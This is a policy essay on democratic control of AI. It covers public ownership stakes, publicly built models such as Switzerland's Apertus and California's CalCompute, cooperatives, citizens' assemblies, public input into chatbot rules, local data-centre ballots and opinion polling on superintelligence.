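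The Commission would have to publish its votes at least every three months, which would still be useful because a president could not secretly change how the shares are voted. It would also report each year on the positions taken by "each commissioner serving on the board of directors", but another clause bars anyone on such a board from being a commissioner. Read literally, the yearly report would leave out the Commission's actual representatives, who would have the most influence over products, though Congress could fix this with a one-line change.

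Congress could create a stronger safeguard by, for instance, dividing the votes among state pension funds, because the president cannot dismiss their trustees. Fifty funds would be harder to capture than one commission, but their trustees would also find it harder to agree, and many would care more about retirees' income than about slowing AI.

Congress could also limit what any board may do. El-Sayed's platform would prohibit mass political surveillance and the use of AI to target dissent. If Congress enacted those prohibitions and let employees and affected citizens enforce them in court, they would bind public and private directors alike. Courts work slowly, and people often do not know they are being watched, so whistleblowers would need protection too. A public body that could only veto a narrow set of decisions, such as releasing systems that fail a safety test, would have less power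 to abuse than a majority of directors. It could not order a company to build a surveillance tool, but it also could not make Larkfield develop software that helps bookkeepers instead of replacing them.

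## AI built and run by public bodies

A public body that wants software to help bookkeepers could build it instead of trying to make Larkfield do so. Supporters call this public AI, and universities and governments in several countries have already started building it. Jacobin's *Democratize AI or Make the AI Oligarchy an Inevitability* makes the socialist case that whether AI helps workers "depends on who owns the robots". With public AI, the public would own some AI systems and companies would keep theirs, so Congress would not need to take half of any company's stock.

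### Computers, data, models and services

A state or university can own the computers that AI runs on and the building that houses them. Whoever governs the computers decides which projects get time on them. In CENIC AIR, a network of more than 20 California campuses, the campuses own their computers and two shared operators run them, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026).

Public bodies also hold useful data, such as court rulings, weather records and official translations. An archive or statistics office could decide who may train AI models on it and under what privacy rules.

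A public body that trains a model owns the model's weights unless it gives them away. A steering committee would usually choose the training text, the languages the model should learn and the requests it should refuse.

Somebody then has to run a service, such as a chatbot or a translation tool. An agency or university that owned the service would set the price, decide who may use it, and hold whatever people type into it.

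A public body can own one of these without controlling the others. A city that runs Alibaba's Qwen model on its own computers can keep residents' questions private, but it had no say in how Alibaba trained the model. Building a public model also doesn't give anyone control over private companies, and it brings in little income if the public body gives the model away, as Switzerland does.

### Switzerland's Apertus

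Switzerland's two federal technology institutes, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released the language model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The Swiss team disclosed the training data and code as well as the weights, and lets anyone use the model commercially for free. Companies such as Alibaba publish a model's weights but not necessarily its training data.

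Three researchers lead the project, which is part of the Swiss AI Initiative and its separate steering committee structure (CSCS, 2026). Citizens have no direct role. The Initiative started with about 20 million Swiss francs and more than 10 million hours of chip time on Alps, the centre's supercomputer. At a rental price of $2.50 an hour, the chip time would be worth $25 million, bringing the Initiative's total starting resources to roughly $50 million.

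Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. The larger Apertus model was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so training it took roughly 6 × 10^24 operations. That is below the level at which the Sanders–Casar bill would pause development, but above the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. The treaty would therefore have blocked this Swiss project as well as the leading companies.

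Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports more than four million downloads of Apertus. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one developer's software may fetch the same model many times. The project's community lead knows of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 adapted versions, including one for Southeast Asian languages. The local company Artificialy built a version of the smaller Apertus model for the canton of Ticino, which uses it to translate sensitive government documents, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*. Journalists in Basel use Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves.

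It is much weaker elsewhere. An engineer at Artificialy told Ibrahim that the first version was around two years behind the best US models when it came out. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, reasons better and can interpret images and audio, but it still trails other free models at multi-step tasks. The Zurich agency Liip tested it for answering residents' questions about the city and found it more useful than before, but worse than commercial models at keeping every part of an answer faithful to the sources. Liip has not used it for clients.

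### California's CalCompute

The California act that made AI companies publish their safety plans also provided for CalCompute, a state-owned cluster of computers for researchers and others who cannot afford their own. In late 2026 it had not been built. Under the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a consortium of 14 would first design the cluster and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. The governor's Secretary of Government Operations would appoint eight members, all academics or technical experts, and legislative leaders would choose three union representatives and three public-interest advocates. The consortium would dissolve after reporting, so the law leaves open who would govern the cluster.

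None of this takes effect until the legislature provides money. An analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) estimated that planning would cost $2.5 million. The California Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026) lists nothing for CalCompute under the agency responsible for it. Meanwhile, a non-profit coalition that also calls itself CalCompute has been trying to raise less than $14,000, mostly to rent computing power, so that it can write the report itself.

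California's public universities are spending money on private AI. LAist reported that California State University would pay nearly $17 million to give ChatGPT to its students and faculty, almost seven times the estimate for planning CalCompute. The price is cheap, at about $35 per student, but the university owns nothing when the contract ends. Other campuses are setting up their own AI computing without CalCompute. The CENIC AIR network had 1,044 graphics chips by March 2026. Echelman (2026) reports in *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* that some colleges are designing their own rivals to ChatGPT while still buying from companies.

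### The National AI Research Resource

The US government's National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives academics access to computers, data and models. The National Science Foundation (NSF) started it as a pilot in January 2024, and by the autumn of 2026 it had supported more than 800 research projects. The NSF doesn't own much of what it shares. It says more than 25 private partners contribute, and GovExec (2026) names Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among them.

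On 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced a five-year, $35 million award to run a permanent operations centre for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) with the University of Texas at Austin (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The centre will build a single portal, train users and coordinate the partners. The award does not pay for research or new computers, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, though the National Science Foundation (NSF) funds some computers separately. In 2023 a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on the NAIRR over six years.

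The CREATE AI Act would put the NAIRR into law. It passed the full House Science Committee in June, according to the committee Republicans' *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026), and will lapse with this Congress unless both chambers pass it. The law would not guarantee funding, and the Computing Research Association warned in *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) that without new appropriations the NSF would have to pay the running costs out of its other research funding.

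The NAIRR may be most useful for letting people outside AI companies check those companies' claims. Marketplace (2025) reports that only a handful of private firms can now afford to build and study the most advanced models. A professor testing whether a safety method works also needs chips, and her independence is less certain if the chips or the models come from a company whose claims she is testing.

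### The public option

The Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025) calls CalCompute a "public option for cloud computing". A public option is a service that the government offers alongside private ones, such as a public university that competes with private colleges. CalMatters (2025) published a commentary arguing that public computing would stop the biggest companies from entrenching themselves, and citing legal scholar Ganesh Sitaraman's work on public options. A public option can also benefit people who never use it, because private companies know their customers could switch to it.

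Suppose a canton pays a company 300,000 francs a year for translation. The canton could run a public model for 200,000, but the company's translations are better, and the canton values the difference at 50,000. The company would now lose the contract if it charged more than 250,000, so the canton saves 50,000 francs a year without switching.

A public service can put pressure on private prices only if it is good enough for the job. If a canton needed an AI agent to run its payroll and no public model could do that, the company selling one could keep its price. The public service must also be able to take new customers. CSCS offers its Apertus service only to its users and Swiss academics, so it puts no pressure on what a Swiss family pays for a chatbot. Customers must be able to move their files and software without great expense, and they must expect the service to be funded beyond the next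 budget. A public service that depends on its rivals for chips or models is poorly placed to compete with them.

There is some evidence from the internet business that a public competitor can push private companies to improve. In 2010 the city-owned electricity company in Chattanooga, Tennessee, began selling much faster internet connections than its private rivals, and Comcast later announced an even faster service there. But the city company had a better product and a federal grant of about $111 million. Apertus, the Swiss model, has neither a better product than its rivals nor that kind of money, and customers who want to put pressure on OpenAI can already threaten to switch to free models from Alibaba or Meta. Its advantage over those models is that its developers have a public mission to keep it open, while Alibaba and Meta could stop publishing theirs at any time.

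A public option also puts pressure on companies only over things their customers care about, so it could help with price and privacy. A public chatbot without advertising would have no reason to compete for lonely users' attachment, but some of those users might prefer a chatbot that flatters them. An employer who wants to replace a bookkeeper will not switch to a public tool just because it would let her keep her job. Public ownership does not by itself stop the race to replace people. Ticino's translation service, for example, does work that human translators might otherwise do.

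### Utilities and cooperatives

Governments could instead treat private AI companies as they treat electricity companies. A utility keeps its private owners but must usually serve every customer on fair terms, at prices that a regulator approves. The regulator typically allows it to recover its running costs and earn a set return on what it has invested:

allowed revenue = running costs + (rate of return × investment)

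If Larkfield had $10 billion in running costs, $50 billion invested and an allowed return of 8 per cent, it could collect $14 billion a year. This limit protects customers who have no other supplier, and the government does not have to build anything. But Larkfield would have a reason to build too many data centres, because each extra $10 billion spent on them could bring it another $800 million a year in profit. The method also suits products that change slowly, such as electricity, whereas an AI company may replace its best model within months.

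A strict duty to serve everyone would also make it harder for a utility to turn down a lawful customer, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon, so legislators would have to specify which uses a company may refuse.

In a cooperative, the members own the business and usually have one vote each, however much they have invested. Rural Americans got electricity this way from the 1930s, after private companies decided that farms were too far apart to be profitable, and cooperatives still supply about 42 million people. Bookkeepers could form a cooperative to run an AI tool they control. Members of a cooperative have more direct control than citizens have over a government agency, but people outside it have none. A cooperative also finds it hard to raise billions of dollars, since it cannot offer investors votes in proportion to their money. The electric cooperatives relied on cheap federal loans. Without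 such help, an AI cooperative could adapt a free model like Apertus but could hardly train a leading one.

### Many systems instead of one

Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) made the best-known argument for building AI differently in *How AI Fails Us*, published before ChatGPT was released. They criticised "actually existing AI", their term for the pursuit of machines that surpass people in general and work without them. They argued that this goal leads to centralisation, because developers who measure success by how much a machine does on its own will put as much money as possible into the machine and involve as few people as possible. Their example was Microsoft's investment of $1 billion through OpenAI in GPT-3, an early language model, when OpenAI had about 150 staff. They calculated that this was roughly as much money per person as the Soviet planning agency directed in 1975.

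They also blamed automation for much of the rise in inequality. From 1947 to 1987, new technology created work for Americans about as fast as it took work away, and labour's share of income held steady. After that, technology replaced work faster and created new work more slowly. They did not find promises to share the gains later, including Altman's 2021 plan, credible because the people making them were doing little to share power at the time.

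They proposed instead to fund many kinds of technology that help people cooperate, such as Wikipedia, which volunteers write together, and the online tools Taiwan uses in public debate. On this view, a single large public model would be only a partial improvement, because a small group of engineers would still direct it. The adapted versions of Apertus come closer to what they wanted, since a hospital, a newsroom and a canton can each change the model for their own purposes.

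The paper's economic claim that pursuing general, autonomous AI is unproductive is hard to defend now that agents can do a day's skilled work. Its economic argument against concentration looks stronger than it did, because AI investments have grown so much since GPT-3.

The seven co-authors have since developed the argument in different ways. Daron Acemoglu, in his 2023 book *Power and Progress* with Simon Johnson, argued that societies can choose whether technology replaces or helps workers, and recommended tax changes and subsidies to steer it. Glen Weyl expanded on the Taiwanese example in *Plurality* (2024), written with Taiwan's former digital minister, Audrey Tang. Michael Jordan argued in 2025 that AI researchers still treat intelligence as individual and neglect its social side. Divya Siddarth co-founded an organisation that gathers citizens' views on AI and has worked with OpenAI,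 one of the paper's main targets.

### Whether anyone can democratise a large model

Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, share the paper's aims but doubt that ordinary people can take part in training the largest models. Some cost more than a billion dollars to train, a barrier they say "no community-based process can realistically overcome". They cite other researchers who describe a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how far communities can control such models. They would therefore involve people in adapting a finished model, where a farmer or teacher knows things that engineers do not. Their tradition began in the 1970s, when Scandinavian unions worked with researchers to design the computer systems entering their workplaces.

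Participation can sometimes go deeper. Elmqvist and colleagues mention a project in which people without formal training helped create data and translation systems for more than 30 African languages, though those systems were far smaller than a leading chatbot.

The objection is convincing about direct participation but less so about democratic control. Citizens exercise control over public power stations without designing them, by electing legislators who set the budget, appoint managers and can demand an explanation when something goes wrong. A legislature could likewise decide which data a public model may learn from and which uses to forbid. Apertus shows that a public institution can train a fairly large model, though its governance is closer to that of a university laboratory than a city council. Its open data lets outsiders check the work but does not give them a vote in decisions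 about the model.

### Public budgets and private spending

Early in 2026 Alphabet told investors to expect capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion that year, most of it for servers and data centres. At $180 billion, the company would spend about $20 million an hour. The table compares this spending with several public programmes. The figures for New York and the EU come from a comparison by CalCompute, the California coalition. Current AI, a partnership founded at a Paris summit in 2025, runs a prototype chatbot on Apertus. Current AI is still raising money, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*.

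| Public programme | Budget | Time Alphabet would take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| Planning CalCompute | $2.5 million (not yet funded) | 7 minutes |
| NAIRR Operations Center | $35 million over five years | Under 2 hours |
| Empire AI, New York | $400 million | About 19 hours |
| Current AI | $2.5 billion over five years (target) | 5 days |
| EU supercomputing programme | €7 billion, 2021–27 | About 16 days |

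The gap in chips is similar. The coalition estimates that the NAIRR pilot had computing power equal to about 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or about six for each of its 800 projects. Marketplace reports that the largest companies have hundreds of thousands or even millions of such chips.

But Alphabet's spending mostly pays for serving customers, and a single training run costs much less. Jared Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations. H100 chips running at 40 per cent of Aguirre's rough figure for their speed would need about 70 million chip-hours to do that many operations, which would cost around $170 million at $2.50 an hour. New York could pay for that with less than half of Empire AI's budget. It would still lack the engineers, the private data and, above all, the experiments that companies use to decide which run to attempt. The research group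 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and that only a small part went on the final training of models it released.

A public team would spend far less by staying a couple of years behind the leading AI companies than by keeping up with them. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, the team could reproduce today's $170 million training run two years from now for about $5 million. It would have to learn the better algorithms from published work or discover them itself, and companies do not publish all of theirs.

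Whether an older model is good enough depends on the task. A translation of a residence permit has to be accurate, and it doesn't become worse because a company releases a better translator. Searching archives and summarising long reports are similar. In a contest, the opponent's model matters too, as it did for the tenant whose landlord had a better AI lawyer. A public hospital with an old model may be unable to stop an attack by criminals with a new one. Public bodies could therefore use their own models for routine work and buy the best private ones where they face an opponent. That would save money and protect some private data, but it would leave them dependent on the companies in contests, where power matters most.

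### Another runner in the race

Some politicians support public AI because they want the United States to win the AI race with China. The Republican senator Todd Young argued for the CREATE AI Act by saying the country "cannot cede leadership in AI development to China", FedScoop reported. Anthony Aguirre wants governments to abandon this reasoning.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when everyone's capabilities are known, the risk of disaster depends on the leader's advantage over the runner-up and the enmity between competitors. A public model two years behind would not be the runner-up, so it would not affect the risk. A government project close to the frontier could increase the risk by reducing the leader's advantage. With enmity at 0.5, cutting that advantage from 0.3 to 0.1 would lower the leader's safety level from 0.6 to 0.2 and raise the chance of disaster from 40 to 80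 per cent. If the companies and the project trusted each other enough to bring enmity down to 0.1, the leader would take full precautions even with the smaller advantage. A government project would also reduce the risk if it replaced several competitors rather than joining them.

The modest aims of the Swiss are an advantage here. "Apertus is not about competing with frontier models from private companies," says Imanol Schlag, one of its leaders. Public computing can still speed up the race indirectly, by training researchers whom companies then hire and publishing methods that everyone can use. Reserving much of the NAIRR's computing time for safety tests would reduce that effect, although companies can also use safety research to build better products.

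A government that did build a frontier model would also no longer need a company's consent in the way the Pentagon needed Anthropic's. Only the law, the courts and its own employees could stop it from using the model for surveillance.

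## Citizens' assemblies, ballots and polls as ways to decide about AI

Citizens can also try to decide about AI directly, whoever builds or owns it. The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* requires "democratic support" for decisions about how AI transforms work and society, but it does not describe how citizens would give or refuse that support. Citizens' assemblies, ballots and polls differ greatly in their power to bind decisions.

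| Method | Who takes part | What it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Act of Congress | Elected legislators | Companies nationwide, until repeal |
| Local ballot measure | Voters in a town or county | Usually the local government |
| Citizens' assembly | People drawn by lot | Usually nobody, though a government may have to reply |
| Public input to a model's rules | People a company recruits | Only what the company chooses to adopt |
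| Opinion poll | A sample of the public | Nobody |

Congress can bind every company in the country, but people elect its members for many reasons, so an election rarely settles a single question. Electing public directors to AI companies would have the same drawback. A referendum settles one question, but the US Constitution does not provide for national referendums, so Americans can vote directly on AI only in states, counties and towns. In Switzerland, citizens can force a national vote on a constitutional amendment by collecting 100,000 signatures in 18 months.

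### How a citizens' assembly works

In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lot to resemble the population study a question and recommend what to do. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one that met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025.

The organisers sent invitations to 7,000 random addresses supplied by the Federal Statistical Office. 734 people answered a questionnaire, and 177 of them, or 2.5 per cent of those invited, offered to take part for four days. These volunteers were better educated and less right-wing than the other respondents, so the organisers weighted the final draw of 40 people to correct for this. They could balance age, sex, education and politics, but probably not interest in AI.

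Members then heard from a professor, who explained how AI works and the data, chips and energy it needs, and from two members of parliament from different parties, who discussed regulation. After questioning the experts, they deliberated in small groups, sorted their concerns into eight clusters and reduced these to five issues. On the last day they drafted recommendations, settled disagreements by vote and edited the wording together on a large screen. The organisers counted 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, an independent audit body and a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

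The last step is a duty to respond, under which a government must accept each recommendation or publicly explain why not. The parliament of Belgium's German-speaking community has accepted such a duty. Ireland went further after its assembly on abortion and put the question to a binding referendum in 2018. The Swiss organisers promised only to publicise the proposals and look for ways to bring them into later debates, and their report mentions no authority that has to respond to them.

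The choice of EPFL as host may also have influenced the result. EPFL helped to build Apertus, and its professor's lecture covered Swiss AI projects. A different host, such as a trade union, would probably have given a different lecture. The assembly then asked for lasting public funding for EPFL and Apertus, among others. Members ended with a more favourable view of AI, but they also rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and good arguments may have persuaded them.

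### What Taiwan did with its assembly

Taiwan held a shorter event but acted on it faster. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *“Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity” Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* says that officials sent 200,000 text messages at random and received 1,760 valid replies, a response rate below 1 per cent. On 23 March 2024, 447 people met online for an afternoon in 44 groups. They answered the same questions before and after the discussion, so the organisers could see whether it changed their minds.

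A few hours of discussion mostly made participants a little more cautious. Support for large fines on platforms that misuse AI fell by 4.4 percentage points, to 85.5 per cent. Support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell much further, from about 83 per cent to 56 per cent, a drop that a poll taken that morning would have missed.

In April the Ministry of Digital Affairs met Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to discuss the results, and Meta and OpenAI provisionally agreed to submit their language models for official evaluation. In July Taiwan passed a law that fines platforms that fail to remove misleading fakes, such as invented celebrity endorsements, according to Melbourne Asia Review's *How Taiwan is trying to defend its democracy from mis/disinformation*. Audrey Tang, who was digital minister when the assembly met, says that the assembly's ideas became law and that deepfake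 investment scams fell by more than 94 per cent in 2025.

The ministry claims less, saying only that the public's views matched an anti-fraud bill the cabinet had recently proposed. Celebrity scams were unpopular, so the legislature might well have passed the bill anyway. Still, Taiwan took up a question on which the government was ready to act and presented the public's answers to the companies within a month, which is more than most assemblies achieve.

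### Public input into a model's rules

Companies can also ask the public how a chatbot should behave. Anthropic trains Claude partly with a "constitution", a written set of principles that the model uses to assess and revise its own answers. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which Divya Siddarth co-founded, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write one.

Participants used Polis, an online tool for voting on short statements and adding new ones. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, and the researchers kept the statements that both groups strongly supported. This left out the hardest disagreements, such as whether AI should put the common good before individual rights.

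About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on making AI accessible. Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. The two models did equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias. A company can therefore train a useful model on rules that ordinary people helped to write, though it remains free to ignore those rules.

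Anthropic has since made limited use of the results. In March 2024 it added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Its own staff, with comments from outside experts, wrote the much longer constitution it published in January 2026. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In 2025 it compared its rules with the views of more than 1,000 people around the world and adopted some changes.

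*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Democracy Levels framework, which grades such schemes from minimal consultation to substantive collective control. All of these company projects would rank near the bottom, because the company chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. The framework does not settle which decisions people should make democratically.

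### AI systems as voting rules

Bachmann and colleagues take up that question using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine conflicting preferences into one decision. They find decisions worth sharing with the public at almost every stage of development, starting with whether to build the system at all. The public could also set limits that a system must meet before release. If five people propose maximum error rates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 50 per cent, the average is 12 per cent but the median is 3 per cent, so using the median gives people little reason to exaggerate.

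They also treat a finished AI system as a social choice function, a rule that turns many people's preferences into one outcome:

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y

X is a user's request, P₁ to Pₙ are the stated preferences of n stakeholders, and Y is the answer. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises school pupils on what to study. Parents' associations want it to mention scholarships, and each university wants its own courses promoted.

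One criterion, participation, requires that a stakeholder who states a preference never get an answer it considers worse than the one it would have got by staying silent. A tester could run the chatbot with and without one university's input and count how often the input led to an answer the university considered worse. Another, the majority criterion, requires that if most stakeholders prefer answer A to answer B, and the system is able to give A, it must not give B.

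No system can meet the majority criterion in every case, because majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a parent, a teacher and a pupil must decide what a chatbot does when someone asks it to write a school essay.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Give hints | Refuse | Write the essay |
| Teacher | Refuse | Write the essay | Give hints |
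| Pupil | Write the essay | Give hints | Refuse |

The teacher puts hints last because she finds them hardest to detect. The parent and the pupil prefer hints to refusal, the parent and the teacher prefer refusal to a finished essay, and the teacher and the pupil prefer a finished essay to hints. Each person's ranking is consistent, but whatever the chatbot does, two of the three would rather it did something else.

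If they vote on two options at a time, the order decides the outcome. If they first choose between hints and refusal, hints win but then lose to the finished essay. If they first choose between the essay and hints, the essay wins but then loses to refusal. The person who arranges the votes can therefore get any of the three results without changing anyone's mind. This is a reason to let the public help set the agenda as well as vote.

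Bachmann and colleagues accept that real AI systems will not satisfy such criteria perfectly and suggest measuring how often a system breaks them. However, a poor score could reflect a real conflict among people rather than a badly designed system. The model also treats the developer as separate from the stakeholders, because the developer decides what f is, so a company could still replace a chatbot that scored perfectly.

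### The data-centre votes of November 2026

Voters had much more power on 3 November 2026, when towns and counties across the United States voted on data centres. CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states that would restrict construction, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026) reports that opponents worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

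These were binding decisions about land and buildings, not about what AI companies may train, who should own them or whether anyone may build superintelligence. A company that loses in one county can try the next, and state legislatures can often override local planning rules. If enough places refuse, data centres will become slower and more expensive to build, but those for harmless tools will face the same obstacles as those for dangerous systems.

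The results are also weak evidence of what Americans think about AI. Places that hold such a vote usually have organised opponents already, and someone who uses a chatbot every day may still object to a noisy building nearby. A yes-or-no vote can also hide what voters would accept. In June, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked likely voters about a local data centre. Given a choice between a ban and a centre with no AI-specific rules, 57 per cent chose the ban. When the centre came with mandatory safeguards, 38 per cent chose the ban and 47 per cent chose the centre.

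### What the polls asked

The campaigners' main evidence of public support is the Future of Life Institute's survey of 1,004 likely US voters. The pollster recruited them from web panels on 19 and 20 February 2026 and reported a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. The institute's *AI Principles* (2026) gives the full wording.

Respondents first chose between paired statements. In the broadest pair, statement A began "AI should serve people, not replace them" and called for human control, protection of children, privacy rights and accountable companies. Statement B favoured fast progress, light regulation and narrow liability, and added that "Markets should decide what works". Respondents preferred A by 80 per cent to 10. The campaigners call this "a clear public mandate" in the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026).

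Pairs like this can steer answers by bundling several positions together. A voter who wants strict rules for children's chatbots but fast development of medical AI has to accept one whole package, and statement A contains most of the popular items. Statement A also came first in every pair. The industry's defenders do make arguments like those in statement B, but few of them would choose to put all of those arguments to voters at once.

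After six such pairs, respondents rated individual principles. People tend to agree with statements a pollster reads or shows them, and these principles appeared under headings such as "Keeping Humans in Charge". Forty-five per cent strongly agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe and has strong public support, 24 per cent somewhat agreed and 24 per cent were not sure. Forty per cent strongly agreed with requiring democratic support for decisions about AI's role in society, and 26 per cent somewhat agreed. Both principles had clear majority support, but less than the 80 per cent in the headline.

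Other polls suggest that the campaigners are right about the direction of public opinion. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that majorities of both parties hold this view. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, reported by The Washington Times (2026), asked about benefits and drawbacks. For *Voters Prioritize AI Safety*, Change Research told 1,741 registered voters that rules might make America lose its lead over China, and they still preferred rules. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) found the same pattern in all five surveys it compared.

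| Poll in 2026 | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, February | Prohibit superintelligence until safe and publicly supported? | 69% agree, 9% disagree |
| NBC News, February–March | Do AI's costs or benefits weigh more? | 57% costs, 34% benefits |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Mandatory standards or no regulation? | 78% standards, 8% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, June | A temporary ban or no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
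| AI Policy Institute, June | Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful systems? | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| AP-NORC, October | Is AI developing too fast or too slowly? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |

The AI Policy Institute's three comparisons give a consistent ranking, with mandatory standards first, a ban second and no rules last. Only 21 per cent chose a ban over standards, which is awkward for supporters of a ban, but the ban in that question covered every system more powerful than today's. Voters seem to like a condition more than the word "ban", since 82 per cent in the same survey said companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that people can control it. That is close to the Declaration's position.

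### What would count as strong public buy-in

The Declaration makes "strong public buy-in" a condition for ending its prohibition of superintelligence. A poll showing support for the prohibition cannot show consent to ending it. A later poll in favour of ending it would be a poor substitute for a vote, because the sponsor chooses the question, respondents answer in seconds, and the result is not binding. The AI Policy Institute found that support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 per cent across eight wordings. If a law required two-thirds support in a poll, the choice of wording could determine whether anyone was allowed to build superintelligence.

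Legislators would also have to decide how to count people who are unsure. Suppose 45 per cent of adults want to lift the prohibition, 31 per cent want to keep it and 24 per cent do not know. Supporters are 59 per cent of those with an opinion but less than half of all adults. Because the decision could be irreversible, it seems reasonable to count the unsure as not having agreed.

British Columbia used a more demanding process. A citizens' assembly designed a new voting system, and in 2005 the province put it to a referendum that needed 60 per cent to pass. It received 57.7 per cent and failed. A similar rule for superintelligence would have an assembly examine the evidence and write the question, then give everyone a vote, with the threshold fixed in advance. Americans would need a constitutional amendment to hold a binding national vote. Congress could more easily require an assembly's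 recommendation and a supermajority in both chambers, though a later Congress could repeal that requirement by a simple majority.

### Low knowledge

Many people know little about the technology they would be judging. A February YouGov survey found that 63 per cent of Americans had used AI but only 23 per cent used it regularly. In the Swiss survey, 53 per cent said they were not very or not at all familiar with AI. Engineers can reasonably worry that such voters would ban useful tools or approve dangerous ones.

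Defenders of public decisions reply that voters do not need to understand a technology to decide how much risk they will accept from it, just as patients consent to operations they could not perform. Bachmann and colleagues similarly argue that few citizens could choose a model's architecture, but many have views on how much energy it should use or whether it should be able to explain its decisions.

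Assemblies can give people some of the knowledge they lack, though perhaps less than supporters hope. In Taiwan, participants answered an average of only half a question more correctly after the discussion than before it. People who did not attend learned nothing from it. The philosopher Cristina Lafont therefore objects that assemblies ask everyone else to defer blindly to a few strangers. Holding a referendum after the assembly addresses this objection, because the assembly can then inform voters instead of replacing them.

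### Consultation without power

An assembly can also make a decision look democratic when officials have already made it. For *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) observed a panel on AI that the Belgian government held over three weekends in early 2024. According to Agence Europe's *Belgian Presidency of EU inaugurates a citizens’ panel on artificial intelligence* (2024), the government sent 16,000 invitations to recruit the panel's 60 members.

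The questions were only about what direction the development of AI should take, not whether it should happen. The suggested reading included books by Microsoft's president and by Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. More than 40 experts took part, but Petit and Oleart found none from trade unions or digital rights groups. After members strongly criticised AI in the early sessions, the organisers changed the line-up of experts for the last one to "re-balance" the discussion. EU institutions had agreed on the AI Act two months before the panel first met, so its members could not have influenced that law.

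The panel went beyond official policy, however. Bürgerrat's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024) reports that its first message was that AI must assist people and not replace them. An official statement published by the Press Club in Brussels acknowledged that the AI Act did not fully address members' concerns about deepfakes and the environment. The Belgian prime minister thanked them and said, "Now it is up to us to continue the work", which was not a specific commitment.

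Companies have even less reason to share power. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared 56 guidance documents with the practices of 130 people who work on AI. The documents recommended involving outsiders partly to shift power towards the people AI affects, but companies mostly involved them to please customers and comply with rules.

Governments can reduce the problem by promising a response before the assembly meets, letting members call their own witnesses and choosing an organiser with no stake in the outcome. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a permanent assembly for the United Kingdom, which could go back to ministers who ignored it. In June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended an assembly on AI and other digital technology, according to Fine Gael's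 *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ireland has held referendums after assemblies before, so an Irish assembly on AI may have more influence than the Belgian one.

### People abroad

People in other countries would share the risks of superintelligence and could lose jobs to American software, but they have no vote in Congress or in Harwood. They might also vote differently from Americans. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. The United States could delay medicines that people elsewhere want if it stopped, or endanger people who never agreed to the risk if it continued.

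An essay written in November 2023 for Imagining the Digital Future proposes that the world spend a tenth as much on improving democracy as it invests in advancing AI, partly to make global deliberation possible. The Living Library's *Global citizen deliberation on artificial intelligence* lists several forms such deliberation could take, including discussions in many countries at once. The practical obstacles are manageable. In 2023 the European Commission brought together 150 people from across the EU to discuss virtual worlds, with interpreters so they could speak their own languages.

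Giving a global assembly authority is harder. It could advise the United States and China, but it could not make either of them stop. To have that power, people in countries without an AI industry would need their governments to win a place in treaty negotiations, but the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would initially put only the United States and China on its Executive Council.
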